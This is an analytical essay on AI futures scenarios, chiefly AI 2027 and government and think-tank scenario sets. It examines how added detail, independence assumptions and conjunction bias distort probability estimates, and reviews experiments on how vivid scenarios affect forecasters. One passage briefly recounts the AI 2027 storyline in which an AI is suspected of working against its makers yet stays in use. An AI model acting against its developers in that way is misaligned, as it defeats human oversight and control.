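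The Government Office for Science used six uncertainties to build the scenarios it published in June 2026, which updated its 2023 set. For the 2023 set, it worked with over 70 experts and defined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Because they were choosing partly for diversity, they could have passed over a future that many of them expected in favour of a less likely one that added more variety.

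In 2026 the office made job losses a separate uncertainty and scored its new scenarios from 1 to 5 on each of the six uncertainties. It also added an optimistic scenario, "Augmented Growth", to better balance risks and opportunities. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use. The office acknowledges that very capable AI could go largely unused because of law, cost or public distrust, but it did not build a scenario for this.

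The British and OECD sets also differ in how little progress they allow for. In the OECD's "Progress Stalls", AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in late 2025. Even the lowest capability score in the British set means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026. The OECD's slowest scenario is therefore well below the British range, although both sets cover the period to 2030 and their authors consider every scenario plausible.

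Agreement between the sets is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the same people were involved in several of them. CFG consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota of CIGI, and Hobbs and Docherty, who wrote the OECD paper. It also consulted Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for supporting their work. If these experts have overlooked the same thing, comparing the sets may not reveal it.

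Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) comes from the Canadian government's foresight unit, whose staff also led two of the discussion groups at the CIGI workshop. Its scenarios show everyday life with AI through prose, comics and invented documents. In one comic, a woman with good credit applies for 22 flats, gets an instant rejection each time and never learns why. Her landlord's software has marked her down because her brother comes over at night to look after her son, and it shares the data with other landlords.

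A team working from RAND's grid would be unlikely to produce this story, because the grid's variables concern countries and AGI developers. Policy Horizons does not consider who would win a race to AGI. Its scenarios can also occur together. People could depend on AI companions, as they do in "Wired for connection", in the same world where unreliable software decides who gets a flat. Readers may therefore have to prepare for several of these scenarios at once, whereas RAND's are alternative outcomes to compare.

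## How much does added detail lower a scenario's probability?

Adding an event to a story can never make the story more probable. How far the probability falls depends on how likely the new event is, given everything that has already happened in the story. Mathematicians call the formula the *chain rule*. For a story with four steps, A, B, C and D, it is:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

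Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027. Newspapers would almost certainly report it, so adding their reports to the story leaves the probability at nearly 20 percent. If the developer has an 80 percent chance of being American, adding its nationality lowers the probability to 16 percent. Adding that the company announces its success on a Tuesday, one working day in five, lowers it to about 3 percent, the largest drop of the three, even though the weekday is the least interesting detail. A scenario's length is therefore a poor guide to its probability, because many sentences in a long story are almost certain to be true if the earlier ones are.

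Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, recommends asking how a forecast's author knows each detail. In *Burdensome Details*, he imagines a forecast in which China refuses to abide by an agreement on nanotechnology and an arms race follows. Even a very good argument that an arms race is coming wouldn't show that China will be the country that refuses.

Kokotajlo's year-by-year method in *What 2026 looks like* follows the order of the chain rule. Each new year multiplies the story's probability by another factor below one, so the story up to 2023 is more probable than the story up to 2026. *AI 2027* and its critics agree that a scenario becomes less probable as it extends further, but they disagree about how fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their forecast up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, and Gary Marcus, one of the critics, thinks each passage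 is less likely than the one before to come true on time.

### Marcus's calculation

Marcus supposed that eight unlikely things would all have to happen for *AI 2027* to come true, and gave each a 5 percent chance. For simplicity he treated them as *independent*, meaning that whether one happens doesn't affect the chances of the others. The probability of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid. The calculation applies only to the race ending.

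He mentions several of the unlikely things, including a cure for AI's unreliability, new forms of AI memory, some very specific political choices, and humans giving up without a fight. But he doesn't list all eight or derive the 5 percent from evidence. He calls that figure generous, perhaps ridiculously so.

The result depends heavily on that figure. Eight independent steps with a 50 percent chance each have a joint probability of 0.4 percent. At 80 percent each it is 17 percent, and at 90 percent each it is 43 percent. Marcus reports that one of the three forecasts in the scenario's appendix gave a 50 percent chance of superhuman coding by 2027. If he thinks that forecast is wrong, he would need an argument for lowering the estimate from 50 percent to 5.

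The assumption of independence affects the result even more. If eight events each have a 5 percent chance, the chance that all of them happen can be anywhere from zero to 5 percent, depending on how they are connected. If a single cause produced either all eight or none, the chance would be 5 percent, more than a billion times Marcus's answer.

The technical steps in *AI 2027* are connected. Agent-1 helps build Agent-2, which helps build Agent-3, so anyone who saw Agent-2 arrive on schedule should become more confident that Agent-3 will too.

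Treating a scenario's steps as independent can greatly understate its probability, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI progress is fast. If it is fast, each of eight steps has a 90 percent chance of happening, independently of the others. If it is slow, each has a 10 percent chance. Someone who doesn't know whether progress is fast or slow should give each step a chance of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34 percent. Treating the steps as independent then gives all eight a probability of 0.34⁸, or about 0.02 percent. The true probability is 0.3 × 0.9⁸ + 0.7 × 0.1⁸, or about 13 percent, which is roughly 700 times as high.

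The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates the probability of each step on the steps before it. The first step has a 34 percent chance. If it happens, the world is probably a fast one, so the chance of the second step rises to about 74 percent. After two successes, the third step has a chance of about 88 percent, and each later step has a chance close to 90 percent. Almost all the doubt is about which world we are in, and a forecaster who multiplies together eight chances of 34 percent counts that doubt eight times.

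A story can also be less likely than multiplying the separate chances of its steps would suggest, because one step can make another less likely. *AI 2027* requires both frightening progress in AI and no major government intervention until AI engineering is automated, but such progress would probably make governments more willing to intervene.

One dispute about *AI 2027* is whether its obstacles are separate. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years without help from AI, and predicted that it would take about one year with it. Steve Newman objected that this would require nearly every part of AI research to speed up enormously. He was applying Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If 1 percent of the work could not go any faster, the whole could never go more than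 100 times faster. On this view, the forecast is a long conjunction that requires each part of research to speed up, and a single bottleneck would make it wrong.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the forecast already assumes AIs better than the best human researchers at every part of the job. If that is true, the steps that involve automating the hard parts are very highly correlated, because the same assumption covers them all. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious bottleneck, since greater skill doesn't directly produce more chips. Many of Newman's steps therefore don't need separate probability estimates, but at least one still does.

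### The multiple-stage fallacy

Making something look improbable by dividing it into stages is called the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. At 50 percent for each of the two remaining stages, his chance would have been 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at about 75 percent.

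Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used Nate Silver's stage-by-stage estimate of Trump's chances of winning the nomination to describe three errors. First, people multiply the chances that each stage seems to have today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. Even those who know this don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won so many delegates that Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place. Third, people tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

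*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two fictional characters, gives a numerical example of this last error. Suppose something has a 90 percent chance of happening, and someone divides it into 24 independent stages. If they give each stage a 95 percent chance, which sounds confident, the overall chance comes out at only 29 percent. To reach 90 percent, they would have to give each stage a chance of about 99.6 percent, and few people would dare to do that 24 times in a row.

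Yudkowsky goes too far in advising people never to estimate a probability by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. One of the people he criticized was Jeff Kaufman, who had used this method to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (jefftk, 2016) that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none that seemed likely enough to matter. He agreed that it is very hard to properly imagine that several surprising things have already happened, and he thought this was a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

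Kaufman also pointed out that two examples can't show that a method usually fails. Businesses routinely estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product by multiplying the rates for each step. He says this works pretty well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can measure each rate from thousands of customers, and forecasters have no comparable data on the steps to AGI. His examples support dividing a question into stages more than they support trusting the multiplied result when every number is a guess.

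A commenter on the dialogue joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule of probability is false. The rule is always true, but people misapply it when they treat optional stages as necessary or estimate a stage's probability without assuming that the earlier stages have happened.

Marcus's calculation makes both mistakes. He treats the steps as independent, and he says that if any one of them doesn't happen, "the entire scenario falls apart". But some steps have substitutes. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted that China would steal Agent-2 by early 2027, as it does in the story. He thought this would matter little to the overall story, because China might instead bring its AI companies under state control, and American intelligence would notice and the US would react in much the same way.

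None of this shows that *AI 2027* was likely. Marcus was right to ask for the steps' probabilities, and anyone who rejects his answer still has to say which steps are optional and how likely each of the others is.

### Exact path, near miss or mechanism?

Marcus calculated the chance that everything in *AI 2027* happens on schedule, which nobody, including its authors, expects. Any sufficiently detailed history has a tiny probability in advance, including the one that actually happens, so a near-zero probability for the exact path is a poor reason to dismiss a scenario.

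A reader may care more about whether events will roughly follow the story than about whether every step happens. In the example with fast and slow worlds, there is about a 13 percent chance that all eight steps happen and about a 29 percent chance that at least six do. Allowing the steps to happen a year late would raise both figures.

Events did not follow the exact path in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. As *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledges, American restrictions on chip exports to China came in 2022, about two years earlier than in the essay. AI matched human players at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, about three years earlier than predicted, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. Scott Alexander still thought the essay could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. He was Kokotajlo's colleague by then, and a less friendly reader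 might set a stricter standard. Anyone who says a scenario will be roughly right should therefore say beforehand how much error that allows.

A forecaster can also claim only that the scenario's main mechanism will operate at some point. For *AI 2027*, the claim would be that AI will automate AI research and progress will then speed up dramatically. This can be true even if almost every date and name in the story is wrong. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything within 2027, but its authors thought it plausible that this could happen up to five times slower or faster.

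Marcus sometimes discusses the exact path and sometimes the mechanism. He says that if one advance is late, the whole timeline moves back, but that delay would leave the mechanism intact. He also writes that he can't promise AGI won't arrive within ten years. This expresses far less doubt than a probability of 4 in 100 billion, and it is more relevant to a government deciding whether to prepare.

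The authors' first two confirmed bets were about these looser claims. Diego Basch bet them $100 at even odds that AI would not reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, which tests one part of the mechanism but allows 21 months more than the story does. Jan Kulveit risked $800 to win $100 that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than the 2021 essay. A panel will decide that bet in April 2028, because how closely the story matches events is a matter of judgement.

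Evidence that AI could automate AI research only partly supports the rest of the scenario. That automation could happen in 2029, for example, and still lead to an outcome nothing like either ending.

### Why the likeliest story can be untypical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and someone tosses it ten times. The most likely sequence is ten heads, because heads is the more likely result on every toss. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Any one sequence with six heads and four tails is only about a fifth as likely. But there are 210 such sequences, so the chance of getting six heads in some order is about 25 percent, and six is the most likely number of heads. A forecaster who had to name one exact sequence should choose ten heads and expect about four mistakes.

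A single-trajectory scenario has the same problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained it when Yitzi, a reader, wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest all slow AI down. They supposed that each shock had a 30 percent chance. A story made up of the most likely events would include none of them, yet if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. The chance of all three, as in Yitzi's version, is under 3 percent.

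Independence matters here too, but in the opposite direction. A war over Taiwan might well cause a market crash. If the three shocks always came together, the chance of at least one would fall to 30 percent, and the chance of all three would rise to 30 percent. Yitzi's story would then be much less far-fetched, and a story without shocks would be more typical than the authors suggested. The true figures probably lie between these and the ones for independent shocks, and many other shocks are possible.

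Harms calls *AI 2027* "unrealistically smooth" because each step in it is the most plausible next one. Harms compares choosing steps this way to the *planning fallacy*, the habit of planning a project as though nothing will go wrong. Adding a couple of strange events would make the scenario more like real history, which is full of them, but also less probable, because any particular strange event will probably not happen.

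Leaving out surprises also tends to make a scenario too fast. Harms argues that a hardware breakthrough can speed AI up less than strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation can slow it down. He predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast, because something unlikely would have happened that the story left out. Readers can partly correct for this by expecting delays without guessing their cause. The story's politics are harder to correct, since a war or a crash could change who builds AGI as well as when.

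### Do several stories hold more of the probability?

The same arithmetic applies to scenario sets, because each vignette also requires several things to be true at once. In RAND's scenario "The Corked Bottle", as geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises it, the world responds to a large-scale AI malfunction by halting several developers' work on AGI. A war or a public backlash could also cause a halt, so the vignette is less probable than its cell in RAND's grid, which requires only several developers and a halt.

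Publishing more scenarios makes a set look more comprehensive, but even eight such vignettes may have a low total probability. RAND gives no figures, but if each had a 2 percent chance and no two could happen together, the total would be 16 percent, leaving 84 percent for futures the set doesn't describe.

A set of scenarios can still leave out many futures. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, tells five stories, while its yes-or-no questions allow 210 combinations of answers after exclusions. If those combinations were equally likely, any five would have a total probability of about 2.4 percent. They aren't equally likely, and each story stands for a group of similar combinations. But the stories also contain details that the questions don't determine. In the "Plateau" story, for example, a lack of data limits progress. If a shortage of electricity limited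 it instead, the outcome would fit the general idea of a plateau but not the story.

The fairest way to read a set of scenarios is to treat each one as an example of a broader group of futures, which may be many times more probable than the scenario itself. This works only if the authors define which futures belong to each group. RAND's grid and CFG's questions partly do this, but a vignette alone doesn't.

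Each of RAND's vignettes also makes far fewer claims than *AI 2027*, so one of them could easily be more probable than the whole of the longer story. This advantage comes from brevity, and a forecast with only one scenario could have it too.

Several separate stories can have a higher total probability than a single story with several endings. Both endings of *AI 2027* depend on everything that happens before the branch point. If those events have a 5 percent chance, all the endings together have at most a 5 percent chance, no matter how many are added. RAND's eight futures don't have to share a detailed past, so when one becomes less likely, others can become more likely. Their total probability is still limited to that of the one assumption they all share, that AGI is possible and would be transformative.

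## Do vivid scenarios make people misjudge what is likely?

Adding an event to a story can't make it more probable, but people often judge the longer story more likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent in the first group and 0.47 percent in the second. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

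The forecasters who read about the invasion gave an estimate more than three times as high, even though a combination of events can't be more probable than one of those events alone.

A second question at the congress, about American oil consumption falling by 30 percent in a year, showed a smaller effect. The average probability estimate was 0.22 percent for the fall alone and 0.36 percent for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The psychologists suspected that the gap was smaller because a fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

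They had run a similar test in April 1982 on 245 students at the University of British Columbia. Half estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2 percent. The others estimated the chance that a California earthquake would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1 percent, even though California is only a small part of North America and floods have many other causes.

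### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman explain these results by the causal link between the two events. Someone who reads about an invasion and a break in relations naturally asks how likely a break would be if the Soviet Union invaded. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate of both events happening. Suppose the invasion has a 1 percent chance and would lead to a break 40 percent of the time. The chance of both is then 0.4 percent, but a person who starts from 40 percent and adjusts downwards will probably stop too soon.

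To test how much the link mattered, the psychologists told students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey of men. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of 115 students, 58 percent chose the second answer, which can't be more probable than the first. Other students got a version in which Mr F. had the heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55. This removed the connection between the two facts without changing the probability of either, and the share of wrong answers fell to 29 percent.

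Motives can have the same effect as causes. In another problem, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. When the list included the conclusion that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it as more likely than drug addiction. That figure was 50 percent when the conclusion added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The added motive can't make the conclusion more likely, because he might have killed the employee for some other reason. The psychologists found that a motive has this effect when it explains the action well, is fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't have occurred to people unprompted.

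Good scenario writers supply this kind of motive. In *AI 2027*, a committee suspects an AI of working against its makers but keeps using it for fear of losing the lead to China. That fear makes such a reckless decision easier for many readers to believe, but including it also makes the claim narrower.

A detail that clashes with the rest of a story can make it less convincing. In another problem, students read about a man named Bill, described as unimaginative and generally lifeless. They judged the statement that he was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby less probable than either of its parts, because the two parts didn't fit together. Kokotajlo and his co-authors value rewriting a scenario until its parts are consistent, because this exposes mistakes. But the rewriting also removes contradictions that would have made a reader suspicious, and the story as a whole remains improbable.

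Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting limits on its probability. But they called it "highly misleading" to use scenarios as the main way of assessing probability.

One of their reasons was the error they had found in Istanbul. The other was that stories make an outcome seem more likely if it comes about through a series of likely steps, as the success of a careful plan does. The plan may be just as likely to fail, but it can fail in many ways, each unlikely, and a story about any one looks far-fetched. Each shock that could delay AGI, such as a war over Taiwan or a stock market crash, is also unlikely and makes a far-fetched story, so a reader who judges by stories will tend to underestimate the chance that at least one happens.

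### Is it really a mistake?

The best-known problem in this research concerns Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the *conjunction fallacy*, a term they use only when people compare a combination directly with one of its parts.

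Critics object that the students may have understood the question differently. In ordinary conversation, someone who offers "a bank teller" as the alternative to "a bank teller and a feminist" seems to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. If the students read the question that way, it was sensible to prefer "a bank teller and a feminist".

The psychologists tested whether misunderstanding explained these mistakes. When they reworded the first statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent of students still rated the combination as more probable. When they offered a choice of bets on Linda that would pay $10, 56 percent chose the combination. In a similar study of doctors judging patients' symptoms, the average error rate was 91 percent, and 60 of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question said they hadn't assumed that a symptom listed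 alone was the patient's only one. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains some of the mistakes about Linda, but many remain.

This explanation accounts for even less of the Istanbul result. Each forecaster there saw only one version of the question, so nothing suggested that "a suspension of relations" meant "a suspension without an invasion".

People may prefer a specific statement because it is more useful. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6 to 9 percent inflation can be more useful than one of 3 to 12 percent, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Similarly, a reader could value *AI 2027* for how much it would tell them if it were true, while thinking it less probable than a vaguer forecast. This is a good reason to write a detailed scenario, but it doesn't excuse errors in numerical estimates or bets, where people have to say how likely something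 is.

Critics also object to the way researchers ask for probabilities. In one version of the heart attack problem, students estimated what percentage of the men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. When the psychologists asked instead how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25 percent made this mistake. When they also asked students to estimate first how many of the men were over 55, only 11 percent made it.

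The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later used results like these to argue that people reason well about frequencies. He also questioned whether their judgements of single events can be called mistaken, because on one view of probability single events don't have probabilities. His first point means that people can avoid the error by thinking about the question in terms of frequencies. But the Istanbul forecasters were mistaken on any view of probability, because a bet on both an invasion and a diplomatic break can't win unless a bet on the break alone also wins.

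Counting cases is also harder for AGI than for heart attacks. A reader could imagine 100 possible futures and ask in how many of them AI automates AI research by 2030, and in how many of those China has also stolen a leading model. This would make it obvious that the second number can't be larger than the first, but it wouldn't help much with estimating the first, because there is no survey data on possible futures.

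The strongest objection to the Istanbul result is that the second group's question mentioned an invasion of Poland, which the first group may not have considered. Poland was under martial law in 1982, and an invasion was a believable way for relations between the superpowers to collapse. Suppose that thinking about Poland raised a forecaster's estimate of a diplomatic break, from any cause, to 0.6 percent. That forecaster could then consistently give 0.47 percent to an invasion followed by a break. Nobody at the congress answered both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the mistake may have been the first group's for overlooking Poland.

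Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't show which group's estimate was more accurate, because both groups gave the events less than a 1 percent chance.

New information can't explain errors by people who saw all the statements together. In one such test, 96 Stanford students read about a runner whose best mile that season was 4 minutes 6 seconds. They ranked several predictions for his next race, including that he would run the second half in under 1:55, that he would finish in under four minutes, and that he would do both. Forty-eight percent ranked doing both as more likely than either one alone. A causal link between events can therefore mislead people even when they can compare all the statements.

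It is less clear how often people make these errors outside the laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they say the results are not an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. They regard the errors as an extreme symptom of a more general tendency to overestimate the likelihood of whatever is easy to picture or fits a familiar pattern. A vivid scenario could therefore lead a reader to overestimate its likelihood without causing an outright contradiction in their judgments.

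### Why a set of scenarios can add up to more than 100 percent

Writing several scenarios might reduce the problem, because a reader with eight futures in mind is less likely to become attached to one. Companies have long paid consultants to lead exercises of this kind to reduce overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, tested such exercises on some of them and described the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*.

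According to Econlib, an economics website, he had the experts imagine many possible futures for Canada, which then seemed at risk of breaking up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should when exactly one outcome must happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 percent. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, so the exercise made them less accurate.

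Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but those who specialised in the country under discussion were the most affected by the exercise. Hedgehogs dismissed the stranger futures and kept their estimates more consistent. A likely reason is that specialists know enough to make almost any story believable. An expert on Canada can work out which provinces would stay with Ontario if Quebec left, and why Alberta might look to the United States. Tetlock says that as the stories become more specific, other possibilities get harder to keep in mind.

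An expert who noticed that their estimates added up to 158 percent could divide each one by 1.58, which would turn 40 percent into about 25 percent. The total would then be 100 percent, but if some stories had raised their estimates more than others, those estimates would still be too high relative to the rest.

Most published scenario sets come without probabilities, so readers rarely get the chance to notice that their own estimates add up to more than 100 percent. A reader who thought each of RAND's eight vignettes had perhaps a one in five chance would have given them a total of 160 percent. The correct total is below 100 percent, since the eight leave out many possible futures.

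The rise in total probability when people split a general outcome into specific versions is called the *unpacking effect*. Amos Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, offered an explanation in 1994 that they called *support theory*. It starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

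P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

According to the theory, a general description also usually has less support than its specific versions have together, because people don't think of all the versions themselves. Suppose "Canada breaks up" has a support of 2 and "Canada stays together" has 8. The judged probability of a break-up is then 2/10, or 20 percent. If someone lists three ways it could happen, with supports of 1, 1 and 1.5, the total support for a break-up rises to 3.5 and its judged probability rises to 3.5/11.5, or about 30 percent, without any new evidence about Canada.

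The same theory explains how a person who judges outcomes one at a time can overestimate all of them, so that the total exceeds 100 percent. In an invented example, four outcomes each have a support of 1, and the person compares the first with "anything else". If all three alternatives came fully to mind, they would have a support of 3 and the first outcome would get 1/4, or 25 percent. Lumped together as "anything else", they might have a support of only 1.5, which gives the first outcome 1/2.5, or 40 percent. If the person judges the other three outcomes in the same way, the total is 160 percent.

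Under the theory, estimates for only two possibilities will add up to 100 percent, because each is the only alternative to the other. The excess over 100 percent comes from dividing the future into more than two parts, as a set of scenarios does.

Support theory suggests that a single story adds support to one path and leaves everything else vague. A set adds support to several competing paths, so a reader may be less sure of any one of them. But the futures that nobody described remain vague in both cases, and a reader of a set may be more confident that the truth lies somewhere among the stories. The theory's partial remedy is to describe the alternatives in as much detail. In the Canadian example, listing reasons the country might hold together could raise the support for that outcome from 8 to 12, and the judged probability of a break-up would fall back to about 23 percent.

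### Is an unfamiliar future underrated or overrated?

Thomas Schelling warned of the opposite mistake, dismissing a possibility because it is unfamiliar, in a passage RAND quotes to defend its stranger futures. In the foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, he wrote that planners tend to find a possibility strange if they haven't thought about it seriously. They then assume it is improbable because it seems strange, and so don't think about it seriously.

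Support theory is consistent with both Schelling and Tetlock. People give too little weight to a possibility that no one has described, and may give too much to one that someone has just described in detail. Describing a future in detail will therefore make people judge it more likely, but whether this improves their estimate depends on how low it was before. An admiral who had never considered an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have been more accurate after reading a scenario about one. Tetlock's experts had already thought about Canada for years, and their estimates became less accurate after they imagined scenarios.

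A question from a 2011 forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community shows that Schelling's problem arises in practice. Forecasters had to estimate the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of that year. The best of them started at about 20 percent, roughly how often such clashes had occurred in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, an event few scenario writers would have thought of.

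*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that trained teams had an average Brier score of 1.44 on this question, about what a constant forecast of 15 percent would have earned. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31. Still, 20 percent was a sensible place to start, and forecasters could get it from a count of past clashes without imagining the stabbing. Such a count allows for surprises because it includes clashes that began in ways no one had foreseen.

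The same tournament included a randomised trial that compared this way of thinking with the use of scenarios. In the tournament's first year, Mellers and colleagues assigned about 1,600 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent across a complete list of outcomes, the error that Tetlock, a co-author of the trial, had found. Probability training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average estimates from several sources and avoid overconfidence.

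Forecasters then gave probabilities for real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Some worked alone, some alone but able to see what others thought, and some in teams. The Brier scores below are for questions that stayed open for at least a month, averaged across the three arrangements with equal weight. Lower scores are better.

| When the forecast was made | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
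|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Over the whole year, people with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still. Both differences were statistically significant but small. Judging from the test results, scenario training improved scores by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores varied), and probability training improved them by about 0.14 more than scenario training did.

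Nearly all the benefit of scenario training came in a question's first week. This may be because imagining different outcomes helps most when people have little news to go on.

The evidence that training helps is stronger than the evidence that probability training works better than the other course. When the team later analysed only people who had worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in the first year, the two courses did about equally well, improving scores by 10 to 11 percent compared with no training. The team combined the courses in the second year, so it never repeated the comparison.

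The trial is good evidence that thinking in scenarios needn't make forecasts worse. The warnings in the course may be why the trial's results were better than those of Tetlock's earlier exercise, but the trial didn't test a version without them. It also taught people to produce their own scenarios for questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days, which differs from reading someone else's polished story about the next five years. Probability training relies heavily on comparable past cases. Forecasters can find these for clashes at sea or Italian politics but not for the arrival of AGI, so a vivid scenario about AGI is harder to correct.

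### What happens when people read about AI?

The closest experiment to a test of *AI 2027* used an extract from its best-known predecessor, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and randomly gave each one of four short readings. One was the extract, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. Another was an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

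Concern about AI rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The vivid scenario had about the same effect as the magazine article. When asked what was wrong with the reading, one participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

This is some evidence against the idea that a dramatic story easily persuades experts. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. The readings took less than five minutes, and most participants probably had settled opinions about AI. Field also asked for agreement with statements rather than probabilities, so someone could have raised their estimate of AGI by 2027 from 5 to 15 percent without the survey detecting it.

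Much larger experiments on the general public have found small effects from even shorter texts. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines and opening lines to participants in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. In two of the experiments, participants rated on a five-point scale how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" a catastrophe. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity raised these ratings by about a quarter of a point compared with seeing no headlines, but the ratings mix probability with capability. The researchers also compared headlines on different subjects, so their results don't show what detail adds to a story.

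A forecast's date seems to have little effect by itself on how alarmed readers are. In a survey described by UC Merced, people read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the latest. If the same is true of AGI, the year in the title of *AI 2027* may alarm readers less than the story does.

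Personal detail has more effect, at least on how close a risk feels. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. In one experiment, 894 participants either wrote a story about how a cyberattack on satellites would affect them or read a fixed scenario about such an attack from a NATO workshop. The threat felt closer to those who wrote their own story, by 0.38 standard deviations, and their support for protective policies was 0.54 standard deviations higher.

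In a similar experiment on science funding, the effect on closeness was almost the same, but the effect on policy support was much weaker. A story can therefore change how a risk feels without equally changing what people want to do about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not measure whether people's estimates of probability went up or became less accurate.

The largest change in an estimate of AI risk followed a one-evening event that presented no dated scenario. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard of people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation about the danger. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The survey had no comparison group of similar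 people who stayed away, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from sitting in a room with worried people.

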